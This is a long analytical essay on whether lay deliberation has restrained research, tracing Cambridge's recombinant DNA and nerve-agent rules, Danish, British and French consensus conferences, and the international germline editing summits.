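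*The Cambridge Model* (Lipson, 2003) describes a review that begins when applicants attend the committee's monthly meeting and explain what their company does, which genes they will alter, and which carriers and host cells they will use. They bring floor plans, contracts for waste removal and pest control, and a programme for monitoring workers' health. Members ask questions, sometimes request more documents, and verify the safety level the work requires. A site visit follows, usually conducted by city staff. A laboratory that changes its containment level or location needs an amended permit.

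The process gives the committee many chances to change a proposal without rejecting it, but Lipson cites no experiment that it substantially altered. The committee also tries to accommodate applicants. In January 1986 it scheduled its final inspection of a laboratory for Repligen, another young company, two days before the opening date in the firm's business plan. The committee's minutes might show whether applicants withdrew or rewrote proposals before a vote, which a count of refusals would miss.

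### Other cities, and outside members everywhere

Ann Arbor, Michigan, not Cambridge, was the first city to try to regulate recombinant DNA. Berkeley and San Diego also sought local rules, according to the National Library of Medicine. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 after biologists lobbied hard against it, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

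In 1978 Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override stricter local rules, and it helped found a group called Friends of DNA to press the case. A White House official told Chira that Cambridge seemed to have found a "liveable compromise" that the administration would hate to override. The federal bills failed, so the local rules survived.

Cambridge Day counts eight other cities and two states that passed laws on DNA research. Scheffler counts about ninety communities in Massachusetts alone that had done so by 2024. The smaller figure probably covers the early laws. Most of the later ones concerned companies, and towns often adopted them to attract business.

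Boston and Somerville, both neighbours of Cambridge, had no rules when the Genetics Institute was looking for a laboratory. The company first chose an old silversmith's building in Somerville in late 1980. About 200 residents came to a meeting, and the aldermen refused a permit and seemed ready to ban the research entirely. The company gave up the site. Somerville passed an ordinance the following October.

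In Boston the company sought space near Harvard Medical School, next to Mission Hill. Residents of this working-class neighbourhood had spent years fighting the hospitals over a diesel power station. They demanded sewer monitoring and a ban on commercial work until companies fully complied with the new rules. After researchers lobbied against these demands, the city adopted an ordinance in July 1981 that closely resembled Cambridge's, and the company opened its laboratory.

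Boston's law was almost identical to Cambridge's, but it worked less well because the city did not keep its committee running. Lipson reported that the standing committee had lapsed by 2003. When Boston University planned a federal biodefence laboratory, the university severely limited access to the details, and the city's health commission asked the Cambridge committee for advice on setting up public oversight.

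Biohazards committees across the country gained outside members by another route. In 1978 the NIH proposed to let institutions' own committees approve some experiments before federal review. Critics doubted that these committees were independent enough, and a 1977 case supported them. An allegation that the Harvard researcher Charles Thomas had exceeded his laboratory's containment level came to light only after a local citizen complained to the NIH. Investigators later found that he had essentially followed the guidelines, although he lacked NIH approval for the experiments.

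The NIH revised its guidelines in December 1978. It gave the committees more authority and reserved at least a fifth of their seats for people with no other connection to the institution, who were to represent the surrounding community. Cambridge had required a community member almost two years earlier, but the timing alone does not show that the NIH copied the city. The federal rule also does not guarantee lay members, since a biologist from a neighbouring university could fill one of the seats.

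### Did the rules anchor the industry?

The area around Cambridge now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, and some scholars give the ordinance part of the credit. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe 2008) argues that the ordinance, the most restrictive biosafety law in the country, unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment and anchored the industry there.

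Scheffler's explanation is that venture investors wanted to pay for scientists rather than buildings, so young companies had to borrow to build laboratories, which could cost four times as much as offices and were hard to convert to other uses. Banks worried that local opposition might delay or stop a project after they had lent the money. Approval under settled rules reduced that risk, and lenders and landlords began asking the Cambridge committee for proof of a company's approval. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, later offered towns a model ordinance based largely on Cambridge's.

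Biogen's internal papers support this account. An executive who had looked at neighbouring cities wrote that the battle in Cambridge "has been fought", while the surrounding communities remained uncertain. The Genetics Institute moved to Cambridge in 1982, after its troubles in Somerville and Boston.

The same papers also support a simpler explanation, that companies wanted to be near the universities and Cambridge had room for them. Biogen's American scientific advisers insisted that its laboratory be near MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge. The company told the city that Cambridge was "only a preference", but it did so in a letter opening negotiations. The founders of the Genetics Institute wanted to be within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport, and the company left Boston partly because its site there had no room for manufacturing. Cambridge had vacant land, including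 a large site that it had cleared for a NASA centre that was never built.

California is another difficulty for the theory. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation elsewhere, and Cetus moved its recombinant DNA work from Berkeley to neighbouring Emeryville. The industry flourished in California too, so a cluster could form without strict local rules.

The evidence suggests that the universities drew companies to the area and that the rules helped Cambridge compete with its immediate neighbours. Somerville was also close to Harvard, but it had no settled procedure and lost the Genetics Institute. The rules probably helped because they gave companies certainty rather than because they were strict, since Biogen accepted many conditions but fought the annual permit review that would have left its future open. The Cambridge controversy caused some of the uncertainty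 in neighbouring cities.

Comparing Massachusetts's 351 cities and towns could test this, because they adopted their rules at different times. If the rules mattered, laboratory construction should have risen more after a town adopted them than it did in similar towns equally close to the universities. Researchers would have to exclude towns that wrote their rules because a company had already applied. Bank records would be more direct evidence, because they could show whether lenders refused loans or charged more where no rules existed. Scheffler has testimony from bankers, developers and executives, but no such comparison.

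### The ban on nerve agents

Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm in Cambridge, signed contracts with the US Department of Defense in 1982 and 1983 to test small quantities of chemical weapons. In the autumn of 1983 it began work on the nerve agents sarin, soman and VX and the blistering agents mustard and lewisite. Its new laboratory was within several hundred feet of homes and a busy commercial area. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nerve-gas testing in Cambridge* (1984) reported that the company had told safety officials in Cambridge and two neighbouring towns about the work but had agreed with them not to tell elected officials. The testing became public when safety officials in Arlington, one of the two towns, told its government.

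Schmidt reported in the *Harvard Crimson* that state inspectors found "excellent safety practices" at the laboratory. The councillors were still angry about the secrecy, and they voted unanimously to ban the research until a scientific advisory committee had studied it. On 13 March 1984 Chalfen, the health commissioner, prohibited the testing, storage, transport and disposal of the five agents anywhere in the city. The company sued three days later, and a judge blocked the ban while the case continued.

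The city received two studies. A consulting firm analysed the hazard in detail but declined to say whether it was acceptable, because that depended on the benefits and on whether people had accepted the risk voluntarily. The advisory committee, which Krimsky chaired, concluded that a release was "unlikely but not impossible", that lethal concentrations might reach the public, and that the benefits of the research did not justify this risk. A majority considered any such work in Cambridge unacceptable. Chalfen reissued the ban on 18 September.

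The state's highest court, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, upheld the ban on 1 August 1985 in *Arthur D. Little, Inc. vs. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985), with one of the five judges who heard the case dissenting. The majority reasoned that state law let the commissioner prohibit activities that might harm residents, without first holding a hearing or making findings of fact. The company had to show that no conceivable ground supported the ban, and it could not, because the two studies made the danger at least "fairly debatable". The majority also found no conflict with federal power over defence, since the Department of Defense could do the work elsewhere, including on its own bases.

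The company had warned that other cities might copy Cambridge until the research became impossible. The court called this too hypothetical, but the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, took the general worry more seriously. Its 1986 report, *The Regulatory Environment for Science*, compared the DNA and nerve-agent disputes and warned that uncoordinated restrictions could together slow scientific progress.

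Justice Lynch, dissenting, objected that the commissioner had announced his decision before commissioning the studies meant to justify it. He also noted that the advisory committee had assumed larger quantities than the company had promised to use, and that neither study estimated the probability of an accident. These are serious criticisms of the evidence, but the majority's standard did not require the city to prove its case.

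The ban passes the readiness test because the experiments were already running. It also passes the influence test, because state inspectors had approved the laboratory and the work would have continued without the ban. But the company could legally continue the experiments for almost all of the seventeen months between the first order and the ruling. The court also assumed that the research could move elsewhere, so the ban protected Cambridge residents without necessarily ending the work.

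The case is a weaker example of lay deliberation than the 1976 review board. The Harvard Crimson described the advisory committee as 16 local doctors and scientists, and Chalfen, who issued the ban, was also a doctor. The lay people involved were the councillors, who called for the ban before the committee had studied anything.

The ruling also strengthened the rules on recombinant DNA. Officials in Boston and Somerville had doubted they had the legal power to regulate that research. After August 1985, health authorities in Massachusetts could forbid research they judged dangerous to residents, even when the federal government funded it.

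## Did consensus conferences change research policy in Denmark and elsewhere?

Denmark made lay deliberation a regular part of technology policy, whereas Cambridge had appointed its review board to settle a single dispute. Between 1987 and 2011 a public body, the Danish Board of Technology, ran more than 20 consensus conferences. Parliament excluded genetic experiments on animals from a national research programme, and the 1987 conference, on gene technology, is usually credited with this. But parliament's records give little sign that the panel was the reason. Britain and France later borrowed the format, and it had even less effect on research there.

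### How a Danish conference works

The consensus conference comes from American medicine. According to *The issue of framing and consensus conferences* (2001), Congress became alarmed in 1976 at how fast health care costs were rising, and the NIH developed the format in response. The Danes gave the seats on the panel to lay people.

The Danish Parliament set up the Board in the mid-1980s. According to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*, its purposes were to encourage informed debate about technology in homes, workplaces and Parliament, and to give Parliament independent advice. The Board was only an advisory body.

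Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, describe the procedure in their study of the French version:

1. A committee defines the subject. The Board advised including people with a stake in the outcome and holding a hearing for interested groups.
2. The organisers advertise in the press for volunteers and select about 15 of them.
3. The panel spends two weekends studying the subject with teachers whom the committee has chosen.
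4. At the end of the second weekend, the members write their own questions and choose which experts to call from a list that the committee supplies.
5. On a third weekend they question the experts for two days in front of an audience, usually journalists and interested parties.
6. The panel withdraws for about 24 hours to write its conclusions and recommendations.
7. The organisers submit the report to Parliament and release it to the press.

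The Board generally allowed a year for all this. In its guidelines, it told panels to seek the widest possible agreement and to record minority opinions only when members differed strongly. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the format, distinguishes this kind of agreement from a majority vote or a negotiated deal. Members give about a week of their time, more than the OECD's recommended minimum.

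The panel's control over the questions is the format's main strength. When the Board held a conference on environmental economics in May 2003, the lay members made the economists justify values and methods that the profession normally takes for granted. In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) found that the economists defended themselves poorly because they had not thought much about their own social values. Cambridge councillors had pressed Harvard's scientists in much the same way. But a Danish committee picks the teachers and draws up the list of experts, so it can influence what the panel learns and whom it hears.

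### A research programme without animal experiments

In November 1986 the education minister, Bertel Haarder, asked Parliament to approve a biotechnology research programme. His motion, Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1986), budgeted 500 million kroner, roughly $70 million at the time, for 1987 to 1990. Research centres would get 410 million, training 70 million, and public information and technology assessment 20 million. Livestock farming was one of eight subjects listed. The motion did not set a share for any subject, because the division would depend on the proposals. It also did not limit genetic work with animals.

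Nobody asked for such a limit when Parliament first debated the motion on 4 December. Members discussed the budget, the vagueness of the goals and the role of the Board (Folketinget, 1986). Rahbæk Møller, of the Socialist People's Party, thought five million kroner a year was too little for information and assessment when the public was so uneasy, and he wanted the Board to control the money. Haarder agreed only that the Board could apply for some of it.

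A parliamentary committee then worked on the motion until spring. In its report of 7 May 1987, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), the committee said that the programme could not support experiments in the genetic manipulation of humans or higher animals. Researchers could still get money for work on animal cells. Parliament approved the programme on 21 May by 103 votes to 6.

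Members never voted separately on the animal question. The committee put the exclusion in its general remarks rather than in any of its three amendments, which shifted the programme towards basic research, gave the Board control of the information and assessment money, and required an evaluation halfway through. The exclusion nevertheless had broad support. Folketinget's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44* (1987) records that speakers for the Social Democrats and the Socialist People's Party treated it as a firm rule in the final debate.

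The exclusion cost animal researchers much less than 500 million kroner, because it could affect only the research money, livestock was one of eight subjects, and cell work remained eligible. But Haarder had invited proposals costing 3 to 20 million kroner each, so losing two or three projects could have mattered to a small field. He collected them before Parliament first debated the programme, and so before the exclusion existed. The proposals could answer the readiness question by showing how many Danish groups wanted to alter whole animals in 1987 and had to give up or look for other money.

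The exclusion applied only to this programme and would end with its budget in 1990. Companies could still pay for their own experiments, and Haarder had pointed out that the existing research councils had growing budgets. Denmark later regulated the work directly. A 2004 government bill on cloned and genetically modified animals, in the records of the Folketinget, listed the purposes for which people could make or use them, including benefits to health or the environment and university teaching.

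### Why Parliament excluded animals

The panel could have persuaded the committee only if it reported before 7 May. Parliament's records do not give the date of the conference. The only clue is a remark on 21 May by Elisabeth Bruun Olesen, of the small Left Socialist party, that the Board had "just held" it. That could mean April, early enough to influence the committee's text, or the middle of May, which would have been too late.

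Olesen was also the only member to mention the conference in that debate. She said the participants disagreed about gene technology but shared a sense of doubt, because they had heard so many unanswered questions and so much confusion from researchers and industry. She concluded that Parliament should not fund the programme until the country had debated the subject properly. Her party voted against the programme but was heavily outvoted.

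The members who welcomed the exclusion gave a different explanation. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, said that at countless public meetings around the country she and her colleagues had met audiences terrified by the thought of fantasy animals. She thought the change came about partly because Parliament had taken time to discuss the programme. Rahbæk Møller said that nobody now needed to fear that the money would produce mythical beasts. Lay people therefore probably influenced the decision, but the documented influence came from frightened audiences at ordinary meetings, which were closer to consultation than to lay deliberation.

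Pressure groups had also written to the committee. In March the environmental organisation NOAH argued that public money should not go to areas that industry would fund anyway, such as growth hormone for dairy cows. Haarder replied on 14 April that the letter was conceptually unclear and gave him no reason to change his motion. The committee announced the exclusion about three weeks later, and he accepted its report. Notes of the committee's meetings in those weeks might show what changed.

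Another, simpler explanation is that Denmark was already restrictive. In the summer of 1986, Parliament had passed a law on gene technology and the environment. The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* reported that it outlawed the release of genetically engineered organisms unless the environment minister approved a release "in special cases", and that no other country had yet done this by an act of parliament. The parliamentary record shows that members debating the bill also expected producers to need approval before using gene-spliced plants or animals. Parliament therefore probably did not need a lay panel to make it cautious about animals.

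The 1986 law cannot be the whole explanation, because it mainly controlled production and release. Olesen complained that the programme could pay for research on organisms that nobody could legally release, and the exclusion closed part of that gap. The law also did not stop work inside factories and laboratories. Folketinget's *Redegørelse om loven om miljø og genteknologi* (1988) reports that by January 1988 the authorities had dealt with six large-scale trials under the rules for research and had decided three applications for production, all of which went to appeal. The law shows that Parliament was willing to restrict gene technology, but not why members singled out animals between December and May.

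Most likely, the panel reinforced a restriction that parliament would have adopted anyway. Public anxiety about altered animals was strong enough to impress politicians from several parties, and they gave up little by excluding animal research, since cell research could continue. Claims that the panel did more deserve some suspicion because, as Marris and Joly observe, most analyses of consensus conferences come from people closely involved in organising or promoting them. The case for the panel's influence would be much stronger if the conference took place before 7 May and its final document asked for an end to public funding of animal work.

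The programme did more for the Board itself. Parliament gave the Board three million kroner for the rest of 1987 and planned to give it six million for 1988 and more after that. An engineers' society had also asked that technology assessments carry more weight in the major decisions on biotechnology, but Parliament did not commit itself to following their results.

### Later Danish conferences

By the end of 1999 the Board had held 18 consensus conferences, on subjects including air pollution, teleworking and the future of fishing. Marris and Joly count five of them, including the first, as being about genetics. Many of the others had little to do with research. The 1989 conference on food irradiation, for example, dealt with a way of treating food, so rejecting it would have been a decision about products.

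The conference on "technological animals" returned to the subject of the 1987 conference. *Consensus conference on technological animals 23-25 September 1992* (Skovgaard 1992), a contribution from a Danish farmers' organisation, dates it to September, while *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (Klüver 1998) has the panel reaching its unanimous view in November. Some lists give 1993, probably because the Board published the final document that year. Klüver, who worked for the Board, thought the lay people did as good a job as an ethicist would. He also credited them with "large political credibility", which no single academic could have.

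It is hard to see the influence of that credibility in what Parliament did next about animals. On 23 May 1997 it called on the government to ensure that animals were cloned only for research. *Notat om kloning af dyr* (2002), a memo from the science ministry (Ministeriet for Videnskab, Teknologi og Udvikling), links this to the news from Scotland of Dolly, the cloned sheep, and to widespread alarm that someone might clone humans. Parliament acted within months of that news and nearly five years after the panel had met. In 1987 it had refused to pay for research on altered animals, but now it allowed cloning for research and opposed it for any other purpose.

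The gene therapy conference came closest to a real gating question, because its lay panel considered, among other things, whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all. The panel met in Copenhagen from 22 to 25 September 1995. Participedia, an online database of public participation, lists 11 members. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995) describes the subject as urgent because doctors had first tested gene therapy on humans in 1990 and the Board expected more than 100 tests in 1995. The Board hoped the report would contribute to upcoming decisions in Parliament and among researchers.

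The panel could only advise. In this respect the Board had less power than the Cambridge committee, which had a health commissioner who could close a laboratory. Even a Danish ban would hardly have slowed the field, because so many trials were under way abroad. It would have kept the treatment from Danish patients and sent interested doctors elsewhere.

### What members of Parliament made of it, and the end of public funding

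*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) is the most direct study of the conferences' influence. Joss surveyed members of the Danish Parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and commissioned a representative opinion poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. He concluded that public participation makes it easier for elected institutions to assess technology but cannot replace their own assessment. He also thought it more likely to work where organised groups outside government are strong and articulate.

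Both conclusions fit the events of 1987. Environmental groups had started the Danish debate on gene technology before the Board held its conference, and members heard about the public's fears from many sources. But a survey of politicians is a weak test of influence, because members can honestly report that they valued a panel's advice without knowing whether they would have voted differently without it, and few would tell a researcher that citizens' views did not interest them. Vrydagh's method of establishing what decision-makers wanted beforehand would be a stronger test.

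The Danish government dissolved the public Board in 2011. Its successor, the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, is a private organisation that still uses the format, according to Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference* (2020). The Board's conferences had already become rarer. It held 18 in its first 13 years, and Participedia's total of "more than 20" by 2011 suggests it held only a handful in the next 12. One of these, in May 2002, brought 14 citizens to the Parliament building to discuss genetic testing.

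The closure of the Board halted no research, because no Danish scientist had needed a panel's approval. By contrast, the lapse of the US Ethics Advisory Board in 1980 cut off federal money for research on in vitro fertilisation. Closing a body may block research if its approval is required, but not if it only advises.

### Britain's conference of 1994

Britain held its first national consensus conference, on plant biotechnology, in November 1994. The Science Museum organised it with the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), a public funder of research in the field. The 16 lay members included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*.

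The Times Higher Education reported at the time that the panel prepared over two weekends and settled on seven questions, which it put to experts over three days in front of the public and the press. The witnesses included a seed company executive, a member of Greenpeace and a scientist from the committee that controlled releases of modified organisms. The panel then wrote an eight-page report without outside help.

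Campaigners had accused the organisers of belonging to the biotechnology lobby and predicted that they would manipulate the panel. Marris and Joly say that the panel members responded by excluding the entire steering committee, and even their own facilitator, while they wrote the report.

No minister had commissioned the conference, so none had to respond to it. The only commitment came from Tom Blundell, the BBSRC's chief executive, who said the council would take the panel's findings into account when it discussed funding. This could have mattered, because a research council can stop a line of work by declining to fund it. But Blundell did not say what the council would do if it disagreed, or promise to explain its decisions to the panel. The sociologist Derrick Purdue, whom Marris and Joly quote, asked whether anyone was obliged to take notice, or whether simply staging the consultation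 "is considered sufficient".

The British organisers chose a good moment. In 1994 the public had not yet taken much interest in modified crops, and policy could still have changed without embarrassing anyone. The Danish Board had also originally wanted lay people to assess a technology before companies and governments had settled its future. But meeting early does little for a panel unless someone with power is about to make a decision. The Danish Parliament was dividing up a new research budget in 1987, while the British panel had no such decision to influence.

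### France's conference of 1998

The French government turned to a consensus conference after its policy on modified crops had collapsed. Until 1997, companies seeking approval for the whole European Union preferred to apply in France. In 1994 the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy applied there to sell Bt176, a maize that resisted insects and a herbicide. When the EU's environment ministers voted in June 1996, only France was in favour and 13 countries were against. The European Commission approved the maize anyway. In February 1997 the French government suddenly decided that the maize could be imported and eaten but not grown, and the chairman of its expert committee resigned the next day.

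A new coalition of Socialists and Greens took office that summer. In November it lifted the ban on growing the maize and, at the same press conference, announced a public debate that would follow the Danish model. It promised not to approve any other kind of modified plant until the debate was over. Environmental groups complained that the government was consulting the public about a decision it had already made.

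The promise did cause a delay. Several crops already had the Commission's approval but still needed a French decree, because their makers had applied through France. By withholding the decrees, the government kept those crops out of the entire EU while the debate lasted. Marris and Joly conclude that the conference gave ministers a legitimate reason to wait while the United States was pressing them to open the market. The government chose to delay these commercial approvals before anyone had recruited the panel, so the panel's judgement played no part in the decision.

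The government chose OPECST, a parliamentary office that assesses science and technology, to organise the conference. The office insisted that ministers stay out of the process, which protected the panel from interference but left no minister responsible for the result. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a Socialist member of parliament, ran the conference alongside his own inquiry into modified crops, for which he and the office heard more than 200 people.

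His committee closely followed the Danish rules except where they might have given outsiders influence. It included scientists and social scientists but no campaigners or company representatives, held no hearing for interested groups, and hired a marketing agency to recruit the panel so that activists could not volunteer. Several environmental groups refused to take part. The organisers had only six months, half the usual time, and held the conference in June, while France was hosting the football World Cup.

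The panel was still hard to steer. Its members interrupted their teachers and brought experts back to questions they had avoided, and *Libération* ran a headline calling the citizens discourteous. They questioned 27 experts, then spent 20 hours, through the night, writing their report, which they presented on 22 June 1998.

The panel accepted genetically modified crops on certain conditions. They wanted clear labels and separate supply chains so that shoppers could avoid modified food. They also wanted new liability laws, members of the public in the regulatory system, and an end to the use of antibiotic resistance genes as markers, which scientists attach to new DNA to identify the cells that have taken it up. Part of the panel thought a moratorium was advisable until the government had met these conditions. Campaigners often quoted the statement about a moratorium without the conditions.

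The panel asked for more public spending on research, both into the ecological risks of modified crops and on science generally. Its members trusted public laboratories and thought companies' promises were unrealistic. In October 1999 the research ministry put 10 million francs into studies of the crops' effects, including effects on farming and the economy that regulators had previously treated as irrelevant. The panel's request may have helped, though the government had been moving in this direction since 1997. Field trials continued, and officials still kept most of the sites secret. A large plant genetics venture between the state and industry also went ahead, despite criticism from public-sector scientists.

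Nobody had to reply to the panel, and the government never explicitly did. Le Déaut finished his own report about a week after the panel's, so the panel's report can hardly have changed his mind much. He agreed with most of its points but wanted to ban only some of the antibiotic resistance genes, and preferred to put citizens and experts in separate commissions. On 30 July the government approved two more kinds of modified maize and announced a two-year moratorium on crops such as oilseed rape, which can cross with wild plants. It decided to judge antibiotic resistance genes case by case, against the panel's advice.

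These were essentially the government's policies from the previous November, so most of the panel's advice, in Vrydagh's terms, coincided with existing plans. Senior officials told Marris and Joly that the panel had backed the government's position, and the two researchers think the panel's main effect was to strengthen that position against sceptics within the government. The stricter limits came from a court case. In September 1998 environmental groups persuaded France's highest administrative court to suspend permission to grow Bt176, and farmers, unsure of the law, planted only 74 hectares of modified maize the following year.

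### Why the format travelled badly

By the end of 1999, countries other than Denmark had held at least 19 consensus conferences, 12 of them on genetic technologies. Governments often first tried the format because modified food had already become a public controversy. Marris and Joly argue that these governments were looking for a way out of a conflict they could not resolve by ordinary means. A panel that meets at that stage can suggest labels or liability rules, but companies have already finished much of the research and are selling its products. The Swiss and Austrian organisers thought modified food too sensitive for a first conference, so the Swiss panel discussed electricity and the Austrian panel discussed ozone from car traffic.

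The organisers' choice of question matters as much as when the conference is held. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares the two 1998 conferences and concludes that how democratic such an event is depends heavily on how the organisers frame the issue at the start. The French office was asked to study the uses of genetic knowledge in general and narrowed the topic to crops and food. Critics of the British conference similarly complained that it treated political choices as technical ones and gave scientists' knowledge more standing than other people's.

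Political culture may also play a part. Horst and Irwin, in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, treat consensus in Denmark as a political ideal with its own history, not just as the absence of disagreement. The French feared that the word "consensus" implied pressure on panel members to agree, and renamed the event a "citizens' conference", although they gave the panel practically the same instructions as in Denmark. The organisers expected the state to settle the matter after the citizens had given their views.

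Culture is a weaker explanation than it looks, because it assumes that the conferences were much more effective in Denmark. The Danish Parliament did have a closer connection with its panels than British or French ministers had with theirs, since it had created the Board to advise it. But the best Danish example of influence is doubtful, and a panel that happened to agree with a cautious Parliament would have looked influential even if it had no effect.

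Consensus conferences are also unlikely to stop research. Marris and Joly found that panels seldom deliver a verdict for or against a technology. French industry had feared such a verdict and campaigners had hoped for one, though earlier reports gave little reason to expect it. Panels usually describe the conditions under which they would accept a technology and the institutions they would trust to control it. The Cambridge review board did much the same in 1976, and the council there then wrote the conditions into law.

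## Did the germline editing summits hold anyone back?

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to make a baby from an edited embryo until there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. In principle this gave the public more power than Denmark's panels had, because doctors were supposed to wait for its agreement. But the organisers never said how the public would agree or refuse, and neither their summit nor the two that followed put the question to a lay panel. In 2018 a scientist in China announced that a woman had given birth to twins from edited embryos. The summits probably made some other scientists more cautious, but the strongest restraints were national laws, many of them older than the summits.

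### What heritable editing would do

Heritable genome editing, also called germline editing, means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos and then starting a pregnancy with them, so that the change can pass to descendants. Ordinary gene therapy alters cells in one patient, such as blood stem cells, and the patient's descendants don't inherit the change. By 2015, CRISPR, a tool scientists developed from a bacterial defense against viruses, had made precise changes to DNA much easier.

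Germline editing is still unsafe. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes the reasons geneticists gave at a national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026. An edit can land in the wrong place and damage another gene. It can also miss some of the embryo's cells, and if those cells grow into the liver, an edit meant to prevent liver disease may not work. Doctors can remove a few cells and test them, but testing every cell would destroy the embryo.

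Few couples need germline editing to avoid passing on a genetic disease. When both parents are carriers of cystic fibrosis, each conception has a 75 per cent chance of producing a child without the disease, and doctors can already test embryos and choose an unaffected one. In very rare cases, all of a couple's embryos would inherit the disorder, and editing might one day be their only way to have a healthy child who is genetically their own.

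Some objections would remain even if the methods became safer. The Washington organisers worried that altered genes would be hard to remove from the population and would not stay within one country. They also feared that rich families might buy advantages for their children, or that governments might use the technique coercively. Speakers in Pretoria also worried about the effect on people with genetic conditions if preventing disease turned into a search for the ideal baby.

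### Meetings of experts

The Washington summit and its successors, in Hong Kong in November 2018 and London in March 2023, were mainly meetings of specialists. The Royal Society was one of the hosts. Its *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015) described the Washington participants as "world leading experts", and its *Statement from the organising committee* (2018) used the same words for Hong Kong.

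London was more open. About 400 people came, including patients, journalists and interested members of the public, according to *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit* in Biopolitical Times, the blog of a campaign group that opposes heritable editing. But the organising committee wrote the conclusions. Participants received its statement by email towards the end of the third day, and the chairman, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, read it aloud. The first two days had dealt largely with non-heritable editing, according to the official record, the National Academies' *Third International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2023). That left one day for heritable editing, the question on which the public was supposed to have a say.

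The committees had no lay members either. Ten of the twelve people who signed the Washington statement were scientists or physicians, and the other two worked on ethics, philosophy and law. In Hong Kong four of the fourteen came from ethics, law or political studies. Five people served on both committees. Paul Berg, who had led the call for a halt to recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, sat on the Washington committee. David Baltimore, who had complained about the Cambridge rules in 1977, chaired both.

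The summits therefore test a promise to seek lay consent, not what lay people do when someone gives them the decision.

### "Broad societal consensus"

The organisers of the Washington summit set two conditions for any clinical use of germline editing, even in trials. The safety and efficacy issues had to be resolved, and there had to be "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application" (National Academies, *On Human Gene Editing*, 2015). They also wanted regulators to oversee any use.

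The consensus condition was strict in that it applied to each proposed application, so a single vote in favour of the technology would not have been enough. Public support for preventing a fatal childhood disease, for example, would not have justified editing for height.

In other respects the consensus condition was hard to apply. The organisers did not say who would measure consensus, or whether they meant a poll, a vote, a law or a panel's verdict. They also left unclear which society had to agree. They wrote that the human genome "is shared among all nations", which suggests that the whole world should have a say, but they also wrote that each nation has the authority to regulate what happens within its borders. Without a threshold, a determined scientist could claim that consensus existed, and opponents could always deny it.

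The organisers pointed to safety problems, the small number of compelling cases, and many nations' bans on germline modification as reasons to think the world had not yet met their criteria. These bans were the only sign of public opinion they cited.

The organisers of the 2015 summit asked the academies that had hosted it to create a permanent international forum. They listed thirteen kinds of participant, beginning with biomedical scientists and ending with "members of the general public". They wanted the forum to inform policy and write recommendations, but did not ask it to determine whether consensus existed. Three years later, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit were still calling for an international forum.

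The statement had no force of law, as Motherboard's *How to Ethically Modify the DNA of Humans* noted at the time. It could affect only people who cared what the academies thought, or governments that chose to copy it.

In the statement, the organisers also said that intensive laboratory research on embryos and germ cells should proceed, provided nobody used the edited cells to establish a pregnancy. As a result, many scientists worked on the safety condition, but nobody was responsible for finding out whether society agreed.

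### How the condition changed

In February 2017 a committee of the US academies published a report on human genome editing. It concluded that clinical trials of heritable editing might be permissible after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. Its criteria included preventing a serious disease and having no reasonable alternative. The committee still wanted the public to help reassess the benefits and risks continually, but in an advisory role. It no longer required consensus before a first trial, a condition that had given lay people a veto, at least in principle.

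The Hong Kong organisers went further in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). They still considered clinical use irresponsible for the time being, but said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials, the steps for taking the technique from the laboratory to patients. Their criteria included independent oversight, medical need and "attention to societal effects". They did not mention consensus, and expected public acceptability to vary between jurisdictions.

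One of the organisers, the Harvard physician George Daley, had presented the idea during the meeting, in slides subtitled "Pathways to Translation" (Daley 2018, in *Genome Editing*).

After the summit, the US academies and the Royal Society convened an international commission to work out what such a pathway would require. In September 2020, the commission reported that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no other chance of having an unaffected child of their own. It also recommended extensive public dialogue before any country decided whether to permit the practice. This restored a step that had to come before the decision, but a government could still disregard the outcome of the dialogue.

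The London organisers sounded more cautious than their predecessors. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and did not repeat the proposal for a pathway to trials. The organisers noted that "societal discussion and policy debate" had not concluded, but their minimum conditions were that the practice be reasonably safe and effective, rigorously overseen and "legally sanctioned".

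Legal permission is easier to verify than consensus, because anyone can look up whether a country has passed a law. It also gives the decision to people whom citizens can vote out. But a parliament can pass a law with almost no public debate, so the London condition does not guarantee lay deliberation.

### He Jiankui

On the eve of the Hong Kong summit, the organisers learned that He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, China, had edited embryos and that twins had been born. They confirmed this in the National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018) and noted that he would speak at the summit two days later. He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV normally needs to infect cells, in the embryos of couples in which the father had the virus.

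The experiment had little medical purpose, because clinics can already prevent a father from passing HIV to his child by washing the sperm. Speakers in Pretoria said in 2026 that there was still no proof the editing had protected anyone. The Hong Kong organisers condemned the study's design, its treatment of the participants and its secrecy.

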